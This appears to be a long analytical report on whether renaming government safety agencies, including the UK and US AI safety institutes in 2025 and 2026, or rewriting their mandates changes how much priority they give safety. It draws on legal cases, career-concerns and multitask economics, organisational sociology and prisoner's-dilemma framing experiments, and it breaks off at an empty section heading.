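# Do agency names and mandates change how much priority safety gets?

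## What names and mandates are, and how to tell whether they matter

A government agency's name is the title that a legislature, president or minister gives it. Its mandate is the text, in a statute, order or ministerial statement, that sets out what the agency is for and what it may or must do. Governments rewrite both fairly often, usually to show what they want done. They do so even to agencies that keep people safe from a technology, such as nuclear regulators, aviation authorities, inspectors of offshore drilling and, since 2023, bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether the new words change how much priority these agencies give to safety.

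The question became topical in 2025, when two governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. In February, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*.

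Observers disagreed about whether anything besides the name had changed. Whitford (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, judged that the first US renaming did not appear to alter the work dramatically, and attributed it to Republicans' dislike of the word "safety", which they associate with burdensome regulation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also saw the same core mission continuing under a new name, in a statement included in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, disagreed, arguing that the government was turning from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Their evidence was mostly text: the commerce secretary's remarks, the old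 and new missions, and 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI plans. They wrote one month after the renaming, when the center had hardly had time to act under its new name.

The sceptical view is older than these cases. When the British government reorganised its departments in 2023, the legal commentator Green (2023) predicted that the same civil servants would sit in the same buildings doing much the same things. Green added that such reorganisations sometimes make matters worse in the longer term.

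### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a technical government body that tests advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate the companies that make them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three earliest, in the UK, the US and Japan. Their main work is safety evaluation. Staff give a model a range of tasks to find out how it behaves and whether it could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes also do research, help write technical standards and bring governments and companies together. The EU's AI Office does much of this too but, unlike the institutes, it also regulates the whole EU AI market.

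These organisations are small and young. In 2024 the UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, and the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The UK body was called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce before it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, a name it kept for only fifteen months.

"Safety" in that period fairly clearly covered both deliberate misuse of the most capable models and unintended problems in controlling them. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's first AI summit in November 2023, named both as sources of danger. "Security" is arguably narrower. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explained that English speakers use "safety" for things that may be faulty in themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" where they fear an attack. (Chinese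 has one word, *ānquán*, for both.) Read literally, the new British name leaves out a model that goes wrong with no attacker involved. But the minister responsible did not read it that way, and ten days after the announcement Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the country must not ignore risks from the models themselves.

### Signals, symbolic change and substantive change

A name is one kind of signal, as are speeches, appointments and private instructions. A signal is anything a government says or does that tells an agency and its audiences what the government wants, beyond what the law requires. A symbolic change alters names, words or formal structure but leaves the agency's actual priorities as they were, while a substantive change alters those priorities. When an organisation says one thing and does another for years, scholars call it decoupling.

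A mandate is easy to distinguish from a political signal when it is set by statute, because only the legislature can amend it, but harder when it is a ministerial statement, which a minister can quickly replace. The UK government's February 2025 press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, combined a new name, a revised mandate and a political signal. The technology secretary promised in it that the institute's work "won't change", while another passage ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

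Commentators can easily credit a new name with effects that came from the rest of the document. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, holds that the rebranding from "safety" to "security" removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. If anything removed them, it was the sentence about bias, which a minister could have issued under the old name. That sentence may also have removed less than it seems to. Araujo and colleagues had noted in October 2024, four months earlier, that critics already faulted the first institutes for potentially neglecting fairness and bias. Without a record of what an agency did before, nobody can tell whether a new mandate changed its practice or described what it was already doing.

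### Five marks of priority

Outsiders can judge how much priority an agency gives safety in practice by looking at its budget, its staff and leadership, what it tests or inspects, what it publishes, and what it decides when its goals conflict.

Funding is the easiest measure to find. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026, the US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It received the same amount in 2024, so two new names made no difference by this measure. But budgets are easy to misread. In a fast-growing field, a flat budget covers a smaller share of the work to be done, and the total doesn't show how much goes to safety tests rather than, say, studies of foreign competitors.

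Staff and leadership covers how many people work for the agency, what they know, who leads them and whom the leader answers to. Green's prediction can be checked against these facts, but a headcount is not enough, since the same people can work under different orders. In the American case, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center also had no permanent leader.

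For a nuclear or drilling regulator the third mark is inspections, and for an AI institute it is evaluations. This work sometimes continues after a name change. An interagency group that tests AI models for national security risks began under the US institute's original name and kept expanding after June 2025. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center. The number of tests or testers is a poor guide to how thorough the tests are, since an agency could run more tests each year and still find less. When the UK institute changed its name, Khlaaf warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could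 clear AI systems before they were ready.

Different types of publication should be counted separately. The Associated Press reported that the US center had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking in August 2026 why its reports on particular AI systems no longer came out. Yet NIST has a draft CAISSI document open for public comment until February 2027, on how to measure the extra help that an AI system gives its users. General guidance therefore continued, while findings about named companies' products, which can embarrass somebody, stopped. Publication also affects how well outsiders can judge an agency on the other marks, because they have to guess what it tests if it publishes no results.

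The most revealing sign of how much priority an agency gives safety is what it decides when safety conflicts with another goal. These decisions are easiest to identify under a dual mandate, which gives one agency two goals that can conflict, such as promoting an industry and keeping it safe. The US center's 2025 mandate is an example. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center is to evaluate dangerous capabilities, serve as industry's main contact in government and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An aviation regulator leaves a public record when it decides whether to ground an aircraft, but an institute with no power to block a product rarely leaves a record of its hard choices. Officials mostly make those choices, such as whether to publish a bad result about a domestic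 company, in private.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Suppose a new government cares less about safety than the last one. Within a few months it replaces an agency's head, cuts its budget and changes its name. A year later, inspections have fallen by a third. They could have fallen just as much even if the name change had no effect.

*What's in a name?* (Yesilkagit, Bezes and Fleischer, 2022) uses regression models to examine what makes a name change more likely, drawing on more than 17,000 observations of units inside German, Dutch and French ministries between 1980 and 2013. The three countries differed, but overall both a change of government and governments' ideological positions made name changes more likely. New names therefore tend to arrive with people who would change an agency's priorities anyway.

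So a name can be good evidence of what a government wants and still change nothing. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI systems by their behaviour, treats names roughly this way. It compares the British and American renamings with the titles of the international AI summits, which went from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It argues that each shift had its own cause, but that all of them moved away from pre-release checks for catastrophic risks as the main public theme. This is a claim about political climate, and it could be true even if neither institute changed any of its tests.

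Methodologists call specific events between the first and second measurements "history". *Threats to validity of Research Design*, a university teaching page, lists it with several other threats, most of which apply to agencies. A young institute hires people and improves its tests whatever its name ("maturation"). A reorganised agency may sort its spending or inspections into new categories, which changes what is being measured ("instrumentation"). Governments often reform an agency after its worst year, and a more ordinary year is likely to follow with or without the reform ("regression to the mean").

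Officials have little reason to clear up whether a name or mandate matters. Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as experiments* that ambiguity and the lack of comparable cases give administrators more control over what people say about a reform and soften the criticism if it fails.

Long-running data and comparisons with similar agencies are partial remedies. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, by Campbell and Ross, addresses how to judge a change that follows from events outside the researcher's control, using time-series data (repeated measurements over a period). A long series can show whether a decline had already begun before the reform. Comparing the agency with a similar one that kept its old name through the same years helps separate the effects of the reform from those of events that affected everyone. The AI institutes offer little of either, since the British one was fifteen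 months old when it lost the word "safety" from its name and the American one was nineteen months old.

The order of events can still rule out some explanations. By the summer of 2026, Trump administration officials had directed the US center to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo cited in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center didn't receive its third name until the autumn, so the new name could not have caused the pause.

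### Four kinds of case

Since names, mandates and political pressure so often move together, it helps to sort cases by which of them moved.

| What changed | What a later shift in priority would suggest | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The name alone | The name had an effect of its own | Whether some quieter change, in staff or reporting lines, did the work |
| The mandate alone | The text had an effect without a new label | Whether the wording mattered, or the political will behind it |
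| Name and mandate together | The package as a whole had an effect | Which part of it mattered |
| Neither, but there was a political signal | Agencies respond to what their superiors want without new formal words | Whether formal words would have made the shift larger or more lasting |

Cases where only the name changes are rare. CAISSI comes closest. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". But about two weeks after the order, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If the center's priorities shift in 2027, these staff moves will be a strong alternative explanation to the new name.

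In the 2025 renamings, name and mandate changed together, although the two are separate choices. Less than a week before the American announcement, the government was still planning to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and keep its responsibilities largely the same, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The government could evidently have assigned much the same tasks under a name that included "safety".

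When a mandate changes but the agency's name does not, the change usually comes from a legislature, as when lawmakers delete the promotion of an industry from a regulator's statute. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether the wording of a law matters. But lawmakers seldom act without a scandal or an accident, and an accident by itself makes an agency more careful, so any added caution may not be due to the new wording.

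Signals that come without any formal change help test whether names and mandates matter. One example is the pause on the US center's model reports, which came while its name and published mandate stayed the same. If agencies respond as strongly to an instruction or a hostile speech as to a new name, the name explains little of the response. Finding no change after a renaming is evidence that names don't matter, but only weak evidence in the first year or two, because a name could work slowly by affecting who applies for jobs at the agency and what companies volunteer to show it.

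## Theories of why official words would, or would not, change what agencies do

A new name or mandate changes what an agency does only if it gives somebody a reason to act differently. A judge may enforce the new wording, an official may expect a promotion for following it, or different people may apply to work at the agency. Lawyers and economists have worked out these possibilities in some detail. Sociologists and political scientists have mostly been more sceptical, and have described several ways an agency can adopt new words and carry on as before.

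### Courts and lawyers

A statutory mandate has legal force, and a few words in it can change what an agency is allowed to consider. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. Because that passage doesn't mention cost, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the agency could not weigh cost when it set the standards.

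A statute can also limit how far a new administration can change an agency's policy. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It did so because Congress had told the road safety agency to reduce deaths and injuries, and the agency had not adequately explained how the repeal fitted that purpose. Such rulings probably have much of their effect before anyone sues, when an agency's lawyers warn officials which decisions would not survive a legal challenge.

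But courts mostly review rules, licences and other formal decisions. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed that judges cannot review an agency's choice not to take enforcement action, partly because agencies have to decide how to allocate limited resources. An agency that inspects less often, or moves its best engineers to other work, therefore runs little legal risk. Staffing and inspections are two of the main signs of how much priority safety gets in practice, so court review covers only part of how an agency treats safety.

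Mandates also tend to list goals without specifying their relative weights. Outside the air standards, the EPA often has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Tirole (1993) pointed out in *The Internal Organization of Government* that what counts as reasonable depends on the available technology, unemployment and even atmospheric conditions. A dual mandate gives an agency similar discretion, because its lawyers can defend almost any balance between promotion and safety as an attempt to serve both. They can no longer use that defence if the legislature removes promotion from the mandate.

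An agency's name has no legal force, so no court would order an AI Safety Institute to run safety tests because of its title, or stop a security institute from running them. The ministerial statements that gave the British and US institutes their 2025 mandates have little more legal force. If the new names and mandates changed anything at these institutes, they almost certainly did so by means other than the law.

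### Careers as an incentive

Civil servants seldom earn bonuses for good work. Tirole suggested that their main motive may instead be concern for their reputation, which affects promotions and later jobs inside and outside government. Economists call this motive "career concerns".

The standard model comes from the economist Bengt Holmstrom. Nobody knows in advance how talented an official is, including the official. Results depend on talent, effort and luck. Employers see the results but not the effort, so the official works harder to look talented. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it, but the official has to keep it up, since anyone who slacks will look less able than they are.

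Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, extended this model to several tasks and to different kinds of information. In the simplest case there is one task, and

result = talent + effort + noise.

Noise stands for luck and errors of measurement. If talent and noise both follow normal distributions, the reward for one more unit of effort is

variance of talent ÷ (variance of talent + variance of noise).

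The reward here is the rise in the official's expected future pay, ignoring any discount for the wait. When the two variances are equal, the reward is 1/2, because employers who see a surprisingly good result credit half of the surprise to talent and half to luck. The textbook treatment in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the same figure. It assumes that the official's disutility from effort is half the square of the effort, so the official also chooses an effort of 1/2.

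Suppose the official gets a second task that draws on the same talent, and that its noise is independent of the first task's but has the same variance. Employers then have three equally reliable pieces of information about the official's talent, their prior opinion and the two results, so they give each a weight of 1/3. An extra unit of effort on either task raises that task's result by one unit and employers' estimate of talent by 1/3. The reward for a unit of effort therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though employers know more about the official than before. If the burden of the work depends on total effort, total effort falls by the same amount.

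The general formula in Part I gives 1/3 only if both tasks use the same talent. If the tasks need unrelated talents, employers learn about each talent from its own result and the reward stays at 1/2. The drop is also smaller when results depend more on luck. If noise is nine times as variable as talent, adding a second task lowers the reward only from 1/10 to 1/11. This may well be true of safety work, because serious accidents are rare and a regulator's record in any one year depends heavily on chance. A second goal would then only slightly reduce an incentive that was already weak.

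Safety loses more when the second goal has clearer results. Suppose noise in safety results is four times as variable as talent, while noise in the results of promoting an industry is as variable as talent. The same method gives the figures in the last two rows below.

| The official's goals | Reward for effort on safety | Reward for effort on promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alone, with noise as variable as talent | 1/2 | none |
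| Safety and promotion, both with that much noise | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Safety alone, with noise four times as variable | 1/5 | none |
| The same noisy safety goal, plus promotion with clearer results | 1/9 | 4/9 |

In the last case, an hour spent on promotion does four times as much for the official's reputation as an hour spent on safety. An official who cared only about their career would spend no time on safety. Real officials have other motives, so the model's result is exaggerated, but career concerns still give them a reason to spend less time on safety.

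Even when two goals are equally visible, an official may not divide effort between them. In a related model, Tirole found that a balanced mission was fragile, because an official with the slightest preference for one task would drop the other. Officials also do best to put everything into one task if employers accept a single conspicuous success as proof of ability, but have a reason to balance if only success at both impresses them. So a dual mandate can work in principle, provided that ministers, legislators and future employers judge officials on both goals. This is hard to do when one goal is to prevent something that rarely happens anyway.

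### Words that tell people which results to watch

In the models so far, a mandate only sets the number of tasks. Official words can play a larger part when the result is talent multiplied by effort, so that talent shows only if the official tries. Tirole showed that such a job has two stable outcomes. In one, the official ignores the task, so employers can learn nothing about talent from the results and ignore them, which leaves the official no reason to work at the task. In the other, employers watch the task and the official works at it. Tirole gives the example of a school where pupils can study mathematics or Latin. If universities select on mathematics grades, pupils neglect Latin, so universities can learn little about ability from Latin grades and have good reason to keep selecting on mathematics.

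A mandate might move an agency from the first outcome to the second. Tirole borrowed Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an otherwise irrelevant detail that helps people settle on the same expectation. A constitution, a law or a charismatic boss can set a mission, so that officials and the people who judge them share an understanding of which results count. This is probably the best theoretical case that a name with no legal force could matter, because it requires only that people notice the name and expect others to act on it.

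An effect that rests on shared expectations is also easy to lose. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) studies workers who have career concerns and a contract that can include a bonus. When several outcomes are possible, an employer who cannot count on favourable beliefs has to pay a bonus large enough to be effective even under the least favourable ones. Governments can rarely offer such a bonus. If ministers or future employers stop believing that safety results matter, a mandate that relied on their belief may stop working even if its text does not change.

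Unclear official words can do harm. The companion paper by Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), applies the theory to government agencies and finds that officials have weaker incentives when an agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is really pursuing. Officials then get only part of the credit for doing something well, because nobody can tell how hard they were trying at it. The US center might be an example, since it tests AI models for dangerous capabilities but its name mentions neither tests nor danger.

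The effect of official words also depends on whom staff want to impress. According to Tirole, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which handles American competition cases, stress the legal side of a case when lawyers run it and the economic side when economists do. Each group may be trying to impress its own profession, where its members expect to find their next jobs. A safety inspector who hopes to work for the industry, or a scientist who hopes to return to a university, may similarly care little about what a minister calls the agency. Careful work also helps a career only if the people who promote and hire can see the results. An institute that keeps its reports on AI models private gives its staff little to show for such work, whatever its mandate.

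### Goals that are easy to measure

Explicit rewards create a similar problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the strain on the worker depends on the total attention given. A higher reward for one task then draws attention away from the rest. If an important task is hard to measure, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if the other tasks can be measured well.

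The reward can be praise or less political trouble instead of money. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, has a statute that tells it to produce power at the lowest cost, and Tirole suggested that its managers may follow such a mandate partly to avoid trouble with Congress. A minister offers a regulator a similar reward by praising it for issuing permits quickly. People can count the permits issued each month but not the accidents that inspections prevented.

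Effort shifts this way only if the two kinds of effort are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other harder to supply (Acemoglu 2024, *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lecture 5*). Some work serves both goals. An engineer who studies why a reactor component fails may make the plant both safer and cheaper to run. Promotion and safety conflict most when the same few people have to do separate jobs for each, or when an agency must decide whether to approve a product.

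So new wording helps only if it changes what an agency's superiors measure. If a legislature deletes "promote" from a statute but the minister still asks for the permit figures each month, the agency still has a reason to favour permits. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest a different remedy: putting easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. For a dual mandate, this means giving promotion and safety to separate agencies or divisions. That should work better than changing the text alone, because the safety staff would no longer have an easier goal to turn to. But it also moves people and budgets, so any improvement that followed would be poor evidence that the wording made the difference.

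### People who choose the mission

In theories based on career concerns and bonuses, officials want to get ahead. Many officials also care about the work. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled organisations such as schools, hospitals and public bureaucracies, where staff value a project's success for its own sake if they share the mission. Their definition of a mission includes what the organisation does, how it does it and who is in charge.

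In the model, effort is the probability that a project succeeds, and the worker sets it equal to the bonus for success plus the value he or she personally places on success. Suppose the employer values success at 0.6, a worker who shares the mission values it at 0.3, and a worker who does not share it values success at 0.1. If neither worker has a good job offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between its own valuation and the worker's. The worker who shares the mission gets a bonus of 0.15 and supplies an effort of 0.45. The other gets a larger bonus, 0.25, but supplies an effort of only 0.35.

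Most government agencies cannot adjust bonuses like this. Without a bonus, the first worker's effort would be 0.3 and the second's 0.1. Having or losing a shared mission therefore matters more in a civil service on fixed pay than in a company. Besley and Ghatak observed that public bureaucracies can easily become demotivated after a change of regime, because politicians can impose new policies on staff who joined for the old ones.

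The same matching makes agencies conservative, because staff who chose a mission resist changes to it. In the short run, this may protect safety work from a government that wants less of it. Over time, some of these staff leave and people with other interests replace them. An agency that replaces a tenth of its staff each year takes between six and seven years to replace half of them. A small, young institute with high turnover could change much sooner.

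Names may matter more in recruitment than elsewhere in economic theory. Applicants know much less about an agency's daily work than its employees do, so they have more reason to rely on its title and published mission. Someone who wants to study how AI systems might escape human control could pass over an agency with "security" or "innovation" in its name, even if it had a vacancy for exactly that work. The theory doesn't establish that this happens often. Besley and Ghatak assume that workers can observe an employer's mission perfectly, and in practice a specialist can ask a friend who works at the agency what it does.

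### Why agencies may absorb new words

The oldest sceptical theory concerns how the public responds to regulatory laws. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the American political scientist Murray Edelman asked why these laws so often satisfied the public yet did little to the industries they covered. He argued that companies and other organised groups follow a policy closely and bargain for tangible benefits, such as licences or favourable rates. The wider public is anxious but poorly informed, and a statute with a reassuring purpose calms it. Once the law has passed, most people stop paying attention, while the organised groups continue to bargain with the agency.

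Edelman's theory explains the creation of a "safety" body after a public scare better than it explains the removal of the word. A government that only wanted to reassure the public would have kept "safety" in the name, so the 2025 renamings must have had another audience, perhaps companies and investors. But on Edelman's account, these groups are the least swayed by words, because they can see what an agency does to them. The theory also can't be proved wrong if observers call a law symbolic whenever it turns out to have no effect. To test it, they need to predict which laws will be symbolic, for example those that cover a diffuse public and a concentrated industry.

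In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the departments, job titles and official goals that their society expects, whether or not these help with the work. Doing so gives them legitimacy, which brings money and support. When the expectations conflict with each other or with practical needs, the organisation keeps the structure for show and lets its staff work as they think best, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. To maintain it, managers avoid close inspection, rely on everybody's good faith and define success in terms that are easy to meet, as when a hospital reports how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured.

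Decoupling can work for or against safety. An agency may keep "safety" in its title while its inspections decline, or it may accept a title about innovation and quietly continue its safety tests. The less worried observers of the first US renaming saw it roughly in the second way. In that case, the staff use the new title to protect their safety work, and forcing the agency to act according to its title would make it less careful.

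Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell divided decoupling into two kinds in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries the policy out faithfully, but the policy has little to do with the goal. A drilling regulator that announces stricter inspections is an example of the first kind if it never sends the inspectors, and of the second if it sends them to check paperwork that has no bearing on blowouts. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common because auditors and evaluators had made it harder to ignore a policy openly.

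Budgets, staff numbers and inspection counts can reveal that an agency is ignoring its mandate, but not that its work is useless. If a new mandate led an agency to work hard at tasks that made nobody safer, safety would appear by these measures to have become a higher priority, and in a sense it would have.

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often have goals too vague to tell staff what to do, so staff take their tasks from the situations they face and the habits of their professions. A prison officer's official purpose may be to rehabilitate or to deter, but the officer spends the day keeping control of the inmates. Wilson also discussed the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose statute covers both accidents and disease at work. The agency found it easier to act on accidents than on illness, even though Congress had put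 both "safety" and "health" in its name. An unguarded platform is easy to see and to write a rule about, while a cancer that appears many years after a worker breathed in a chemical is much harder to trace.

But Wilson also found, as Tirole notes, that a clear goal, to pay benefits on time and accurately, worked well at the Social Security Administration. He credited strong leaders with creating a mission where the law had left one open. From 1898, Gifford Pinchot used training and tight management to get federal foresters to manage forests, when they might otherwise have only studied them and educated the public. This mission changed what the agency did, but it came from the agency's head and not from new official wording.

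Wilson thought a strong mission also leads staff to neglect whatever lies outside it. In a passage that Tirole quotes, he says that diplomats take little interest in embassy security, and that admirals who made their careers on aircraft carriers don't press for more minesweepers. The legal scholar Eric Biber made a similar argument about environmental law in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argued that an agency with several goals will systematically neglect the secondary ones, especially if they conflict with its main goal and are hard to measure. The law requires the US Forest Service to look after wildlife and recreation as well as timber, but for decades the agency put timber first, and the volume sold was easy to count. Telling such an agency again that wildlife matters is unlikely to help much. Biber saw more promise in giving another agency, one that cares about the neglected goal,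 the power to comment on decisions or block them.

Biber's argument draws on the same multitask economics as the argument that official words change what agencies do. The two sides disagree mainly about what determines an agency's primary goal. A legislature can change that goal by amending the statute if the statute sets it, but if the goal comes from the agency's history, professions and daily work, an amendment will mostly change how officials describe their decisions.

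### What to look for in the evidence

The theories predict different patterns in past cases. If the law is what matters, practice should change after legislatures amend statutes and not after ministers rename agencies. The change should appear mainly in rules, licences and other decisions that people can challenge in court, and much less in budgets or the frequency of inspections.

The multitask theories imply that deleting a goal does more than adding one. When a legislature adds safety to the duties of an agency that promotes an industry, safety is likely to become the neglected second goal. If it removes promotion instead, the competition for staff time should ease, provided that ministers also stop rewarding promotion. The gain should be largest where promotion was easy to measure and the same people did both jobs. Wilson's account implies that removing promotion should make little difference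 if the same engineers stay in the same offices and deal with the same companies. The US nuclear, aviation and drilling regulators all lost a promotional role. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan has tested statistically whether US regulators with several purposes perform worse.

Timing helps distinguish explanations that otherwise look alike. If a mandate works as a focal point, its effect should appear within months and fade quickly if a new leader signals different priorities. Effects through recruitment should take years and show up first in who applies and who resigns. In Edelman's view, an agency may be busy at first, while the public is watching, and then return to its old habits.

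Career concerns don't clearly support the view that official words matter, because the theory is that staff try to please whoever controls their future. A private instruction from the head of an agency could influence them as much as a new statute. The statute's text would then matter mainly by making the effect last longer, since it stays in force after that head has left.

If renaming an agency changed nothing, researchers would learn little about which sceptic is right, because Edelman, Wilson, and Meyer and Rowan would all expect that result, as would most lawyers. Researchers would learn much more if a name alone had an effect, because only the theories about shared expectations and recruitment readily explain one. Real governments almost never change an agency's name and nothing else, but an experimenter can reword a stated mission and hold everything else constant.

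## Experiments on names and stated missions

Researchers have tested the effect of a name on its own mainly by giving players different titles for the same cooperation game. The game is usually the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both refuse than if both cooperate. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, a paper on a related game, describes a 1974 test in which players cooperated more in a game about "international negotiations" than in the same game about "economic bargaining".

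### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

The best-known test is *The Name of the Game* (2004), by the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. They had 48 male American college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which they called the Community Game for some pairs and the Wall Street Game for others. The rules and payoffs were the same, but students cooperated significantly more in the Community Game. According to *Another frame, another game?* (2016), a paper on how to explain such effects, changing the name can double the cooperation rate.

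Liberman and colleagues also tested whether a student's reputation predicted cooperation better than the game's title did. They had chosen students whose peers thought them especially likely or unlikely to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict who cooperated. A second experiment, with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, used the titles Kommuna Game and Bursa Game (*bursa* is Hebrew for stock exchange). The trainees also cooperated more under the communal title.

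People who weren't playing did not foresee this. The trainees expected more cooperation in the Kommuna Game, but their flight instructors expected no difference, and so did a separate group of students asked about the American version. Confident predictions that a new name will change nothing, such as Green's about British departments in 2023, may therefore be less reliable than they sound. But the players had little to go on except the title, whereas civil servants also know their colleagues, their budget and how ministers treat staff who displease them, so a name may influence them less.

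Both samples were small, and the repeated rounds make the results hard to interpret. Even a selfish player might cooperate early to keep a partner cooperating later. The title could have made players more generous or changed what they expected their partners to do.

### Changing what people want, or what they expect

*Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson, Munkhammar and Mollerstrom, 2012) tried to separate these explanations. First-year economics students in Stockholm chose once, for real money, whether to cooperate in a game called either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. Each player earned 50 Swedish kronor (about $7 at the time) if both cooperated and 20 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 5 and the other earned 80. In the Community Game 44.9% cooperated, compared with 26.4% in the Stock Market Game.

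Expectations can produce this result even if the title doesn't change what anyone wants. Many people will cooperate only if their partner does. With a cooperative partner, they accept 50 kronor instead of 80, which gives the partner 45 more. But they don't want to cooperate alone and go home with 5. When two such people meet, both cooperating and both refusing are stable outcomes, and the players can use the title to guess which to expect. In Tirole's account, a mission works in much the same way, as a focal point for officials and those who judge them.

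The researchers tested this by varying what players knew about each other. In the first experiment, which had 448 decision-makers, some students had a partner who knew nothing about the game. A computer chose for that partner, cooperating as often as live players had under the same title. The effect of the title almost vanished, with 28.7% of these students cooperating in the Community Game and 26.8% in the Stock Market Game. In a second experiment, with 137 decision-makers, the title still made no significant difference when the passive partner could see both the title and the student's choice. This suggests that the title's original effect didn't come from students wanting to look good to a partner who was watching.

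In a third experiment, with 272 students, one player chose first. The second player stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to refusal, so they didn't have to guess what their partner would do. These players returned cooperation at almost the same rate under both titles. If the word "community" made people more generous, second players should have returned cooperation more often under that title, so the four researchers concluded that titles mainly change what players expect their partners to do.

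Their evidence is less decisive than their conclusion. The computer result doesn't fit a simple theory of expectations, since the computer cooperated as often as live players did. To explain it, the researchers had to assume that people are generous only towards partners they believe are generous too. The third experiment was also small, with about 68 second players under each title, so its margin of error was roughly 16 percentage points either way. In the first experiment, the title had changed cooperation by only 14 points at the school these students came from, and the third could easily have missed an effect of that size. It took place in September 2009, and the researchers acknowledged that the financial crisis might have changed how students reacted to the words "stock market".

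Results from the dictator game make their conclusion more plausible. One player divides a sum of money and the other has no choice, so expectations about the other player's behaviour can't matter. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, tested titles for the game and found no effect. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, found a similar contrast when they described choices as giving or taking. The wording changed both behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not change behaviour in the dictator game.

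### Mixed replications

Other researchers have found the effect of a game's name less dependable than the early experiments suggested. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, in *Playing a different game*, report that calling the game a "community" game rather than a "stock exchange" game significantly changes how much players cooperate, and propose that the name affects how much players see their interests as opposed. But *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), by Bernold et al., reports mixed results from a series of games in which players contributed to a common fund. Players' expectations and their general concern for others predicted contributions better than the name did.

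*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the opposite effect, with players contributing more when a repeated game was called the Wall Street Game than when it was called the Community Game. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players believed about each other. This supports the idea that names work through expectations, but it also means we can't safely infer from a name alone which way those expectations will move.

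A name's effect also depends on its audience. In one experiment that Mollerstrom and coauthors discuss, a community title failed to raise contributions, apparently because the students had a low opinion of their own community. "Safety" in an agency's name could divide its audiences too. Sex may also make a difference. In *Gender differences in social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013) found that women in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma responded strongly to the title and men did not. However, the 48 American students who responded to the title in Liberman's first experiment were all men.

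### Working for a cause one opposes

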